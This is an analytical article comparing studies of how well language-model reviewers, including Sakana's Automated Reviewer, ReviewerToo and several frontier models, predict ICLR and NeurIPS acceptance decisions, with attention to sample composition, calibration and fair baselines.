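At the NeurIPS acceptance rate, the Automated Reviewer's F1 lead over the committees shrinks from 0.13 to about 0.05 with its older error rates, and from 0.18 to about 0.02 with its newer ones. Accepting every paper in the 2025 sample would give an F1 of 0.61, which is also higher than the committees' published 0.49. The Automated Reviewer's lead is mostly due to its accepting papers more readily and to a sample with more accepted papers, so it doesn't show that the Automated Reviewer judges papers better than a committee.

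Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the papers differ and that the comparison isn't exact. They argue that no closer comparison is possible because ICLR is the only main machine learning conference that publishes all its decisions and the NeurIPS 2021 experiment is the only modern one of its kind.

Sakana AI, the company that led the project, makes a stronger claim on its website, where it says the results suggest that the Automated Reviewer is as reliable as human reviewers at scoring newly written papers in the field of AI. The similar balanced accuracy on 2025 papers gives that claim some support, but the comparison covers verdicts rather than scores, and the Automated Reviewer was much more lenient than the committees. The test is weaker evidence about papers written by an AI system, because Lu and colleagues ran it on ordinary conference submissions. Human reviewers have judged only three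 of the AI Scientist's papers in this project, all at an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it as planned, but the other two fell short of the standard for acceptance.

### One human score as a baseline

Jiang and Ng used regression to combine the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's seven sub-scores into one score, which predicted decisions on 147 ICLR 2025 papers with an AUC of 0.75. A single human reviewer's score had an AUC of 0.84. Jiang and Ng warn that the comparison favors the human, because the area chair had seen that reviewer's score and partly based the decision on it.

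The reviewer model from earlier gives a rough idea of how large this advantage is. With an intraclass correlation of 0.327 and about four reviewers per paper, one rating has a correlation of 0.70 with a mean that includes it. A rating from an extra reviewer would have a correlation of only 0.47 with the mean of the other four. If area chairs accept the half of the papers with the highest means and everything follows bell curves, a score with correlation *r* has an AUC of approximately

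$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.13\,r}{\sqrt{1-0.64\,r^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. This gives 0.83 for a rating that counts towards the decision, close to the 0.84 that Jiang and Ng observed, and 0.71 for a rating that the area chair never saw. If area chairs instead saw through the noise and decided purely on the view that reviewers in general share, the unseen rating would have a correlation of 0.57 and an AUC of 0.77.

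The Stanford system's AUC of 0.75 falls between 0.71 and 0.77, so the system may predict decisions about as well as one extra reviewer would. Its AUC is uncertain by about 0.09 either way because the sample had only 147 papers. Epstein and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rank 1,000 papers from the same conference, and their ranking had an AUC of 0.708, which is also close to the estimate for an extra reviewer.

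### Newer models on ICLR 2026 papers

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUC of 0.71, with a sampling uncertainty of about 0.05, on the 504 original ICLR 2026 papers in *Style over Substance?*, half of which were accepted. ICLR 2026 reviewers agreed with each other less than those of 2025, so the same rough calculation gives an extra reviewer an AUC of 0.63 to 0.69. Claude therefore seems to do at least about as well as an extra reviewer would.

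The researchers fitted the Platt scaling curve on four-fifths of the papers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every paper had been in a test set. The table gives each model's Brier score, which is the average squared error of its probabilities. Giving every paper a 50% chance would result in a score of 0.250.

| Model | Brier score | Typical distance of a prediction from 50% |
|---|---|---|
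| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.215 | 19 percentage points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.238 | 11 percentage points |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.243 | 8 percentage points |

If the probabilities are well calibrated, the last column can be calculated from the Brier scores. The Brier score is then 0.250 minus the variance of the predictions, so Claude's predictions have a standard deviation of √0.035, or 0.19. A typical prediction would be about 31% or 69% from Claude and about 42% or 58% from GPT-5.5, so neither model would give an area chair much certainty about a single paper.

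Brier scores from samples with different acceptance rates aren't comparable. If a conference accepts 27% of papers, predicting a 27% chance of acceptance for every paper scores about 0.20. This is better than Claude's 0.215 on the balanced sample, even though the prediction doesn't distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez looked at finer distinctions. They matched each of the 224 ICLR 2026 papers chosen for talks with a poster paper and a rejected paper on a similar topic, then used 100 papers from each group. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed all 300 once.

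| Median rating from | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (mean per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones, but none rated posters and talks significantly differently. The human reviewers' ratings clearly differed between those two groups. GPT-5.4 and Claude rated the talks lower than the reviewers did, while Gemini rated them higher. Gemini also gave 16 rejected papers a rating of 8, while the other two models gave no rejected paper that rating.

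The human ratings had an advantage over the models' ratings because they helped decide which papers got talks and were averaged over several reviewers, while each model gave a single rating on a scale with steps of two points. A fairer test would average several runs of each model or use only one reviewer's rating. The sample is also too small to rule out that the models have a weak ability to recognize the best papers. With 100 papers in each group, the test would usually fail to detect this ability in a model that ranked a random talk above a random poster 55% of the time.

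Separating accepted from rejected papers was probably easier than it would be during reviewing. Half of the accepted papers in the sample were talks, compared with about 4% at the conference. The accepted papers were also probably final versions that the authors had improved after the reviews, because the PDFs carried decision notices before the researchers removed them.

### ReviewerToo

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracy. It uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for every role in the review process. One agent summarizes related work, and a panel of reviewers with different priorities, such as theory, experiments or clarity, assesses the paper. Another agent writes the authors' reply. A metareviewer checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and the related work, and then chooses rejection without review, rejection, a poster, a spotlight or a talk.

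The metareviewer's accept-or-reject decisions matched the conference's on 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The published accuracy, precision and recall are slightly inconsistent given the sample's mix of accepted and rejected papers. They suggest a true accuracy closer to 80%, which is also the balanced accuracy.

The sample makes the task much easier than real screening. Sahu and colleagues included every talk and spotlight paper but only 300 of the 3,115 posters, so talks and spotlights made up 66% of the accepted papers in the sample, compared with 16% at the conference. More than half of the rejections were papers that authors had withdrawn or the organizers had rejected without review. Some of those broke submission rules, which can be easier to spot than a weak argument. The human baseline also has its usual advantage, because area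 chairs had read those reviewers' ratings.

Comparisons within the sample are more useful. A single reviewer with no special priorities was 70.6% accurate, a majority vote of the whole panel 75.1%, and the metareviewer 81.8%. The mix of papers can't explain these gains, since every method was tested on the same papers. However, Sahu and colleagues tried many configurations on these papers and highlight the best, which tends to exaggerate its advantage.

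Adding the simulated author reply lowered F1 by 5 to 10 percentage points for the three individual reviewers that Sahu and colleagues tested in detail. Real replies could still be useful to a model judge, because they can contain new experiments and knowledge that only the authors have, which a model's reply can't. But the result suggests that simulating the whole review process can't replace this missing information.

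Nearly all the reviewers also had trouble telling talks from spotlights, like the three models that missed the difference between talks and posters.

### Small models and fitted scores

Huang and Zhou repeated their threshold experiment with GPT-4o-mini, using recorded decisions as the standard. At a cut-off of 6, direct scoring had a kappa of 0.004 and matched 43.0% of the decisions on 8,655 ICLR 2025 papers. With a cut-off matched to the base rate, kappa rose to 0.118 and accuracy to 57.5%. Rejecting every paper would have been right 57.2% of the time, and the difference of 0.3 percentage points, or about 26 papers, is well within the range of chance. Elo's kappa hardly changed (0.093 to 0.095), and the Swiss tournament's rose from 0.067 to 0.085.

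For comparison, accepting every paper with a mean human rating of 6 or more agrees with the area chairs' decisions at a kappa of 0.749, though GPT-4o-mini was given only titles and abstracts.

In Tan and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that ICLR had rejected (96.4%), even though it was given the full papers. But it also scored each paper on ten aspects, including originality, clarity and support for the claims, and chose a standard reason for each score. A classifier trained on those answers and past decisions predicted the decisions on unseen papers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81. The AUC was 0.76 to 0.77 with answers from GPT-4.1 and 0.67 to 0.70 with answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

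The model's answers therefore contained useful information that its verdicts did not reflect. However, the papers were from 2019 and 2021, and their decisions had been public for years when these models came out, so some of the apparent skill could come from memorized decisions.

Adding human judgments on two aspects, usually the support for the claims and the originality, raised the AUC with GPT-5-mini to 0.90, slightly above the 0.87 to 0.88 from human judgments on all ten aspects without the model. A language model extracted the human judgments from published reviews that the area chairs had read, so asking a new reviewer about two aspects would raise the AUC less.

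### Which results are comparable

| Study | Model | ICLR papers | Share accepted | Agreement with decisions | Fitted to human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | o4-mini | 1,000 from 2017–2024 | 35% | balanced accuracy 69% | no |
| Lu and colleagues | o4-mini | sample from 2025 | 44% | balanced accuracy 66% | no |
| Huang and Zhou | GPT-4o-mini | 8,655 from 2025 | 43% | balanced accuracy 56%, kappa 0.118 | cut-off |
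| Sahu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 1,963 from 2025 | 45% | balanced accuracy 80% | no |
| Jiang and Ng | not named | 147 from 2025 | not given | AUC 0.75 | regression on sub-scores |
| *Style over Substance?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 504 from 2026 | 50% | AUC 0.71, Brier score 0.215 | Platt scaling, for the Brier score |
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 300 from 2026 | 67% | higher ratings for accepted papers | no |
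| Tan and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 3,408 from 2019 and 2021 | 34% | AUC 0.80–0.81 | classifier on aspect scores |

The most comparable results are the Automated Reviewer's 66% on 2025 papers and GPT-4o-mini's 56%. Both studies use the same conference's recorded decisions, and their samples have almost the same acceptance rate. The ten-point gap could come from the newer model, the full text, the five reviews or the final call, but the two studies don't separate these factors' effects.

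The AUCs of 0.75 for the Stanford system and 0.71 for Claude are also roughly comparable, since AUC doesn't depend on the share of accepted papers and neither study filled its sample with talks. The two values are too uncertain to show which system is better, and they come from different years. Lu and colleagues also report AUCs (0.69 and 0.65), but these nearly equal the balanced accuracies, as happens when AUC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. They probably understate how well the Automated Reviewer's scores rank papers, so they shouldn't be compared with 0.71 or 0.75.

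ReviewerToo's 80% isn't directly comparable with the other results because of its sample, and Tan and colleagues' AUCs aren't because the papers they tested on are old. A fair comparison would run all the systems on one random sample of papers from a conference held after every model's training cutoff. The newest models in the table are from the first half of 2026 or slightly later, so these results may understate what current models can do.

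Calibration clearly improved agreement in only one of these tests, when Huang and Zhou moved GPT-4o-mini's cut-off. Platt scaling turned Claude's scores into probabilities without improving the ranking of papers. Jiang and Ng's regression and Tan and colleagues' classifier can both change the ranking, because they combine several scores. Neither study reports the AUC of a single overall score from the same model, so the size of any improvement is unknown. The Automated Reviewer was not calibrated and accepted far too many papers, so a stricter cut-off would probably raise its accuracy.

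### Area chairs who use models

Some recorded decisions already involve language models. Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated how much of each text's vocabulary resembled the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and counted a text as model-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. By this measure, 27% of reviews at the latest ICLR in their data were assisted, nearly double the share a year earlier.

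When reviewer scores were the same, area chairs who had a model's help with their metareviews were more likely to accept the paper than those who wrote without one. When Sharma and colleagues had a model write entire metareviews, these tended to be harsher than the human ones. They conclude that area chairs aren't simply handing the decision to a model, since that should have made the assisted decisions harsher too.

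The model's help may not have caused the extra acceptances. Area chairs who use models may be more lenient to begin with, or may decide first and use the model only to write up the decision. The detector could also be more likely to flag language people use to praise a paper, which would make acceptances look assisted more often.

The Automated Reviewer's final decisions were too lenient, unlike the harsh generated metareviews. A model acting as area chair can therefore err in either direction, depending on the model, the prompt and the reviews it is given. If area chairs let models influence their decisions, later tests of models against those decisions will partly measure how well one model agrees with another.
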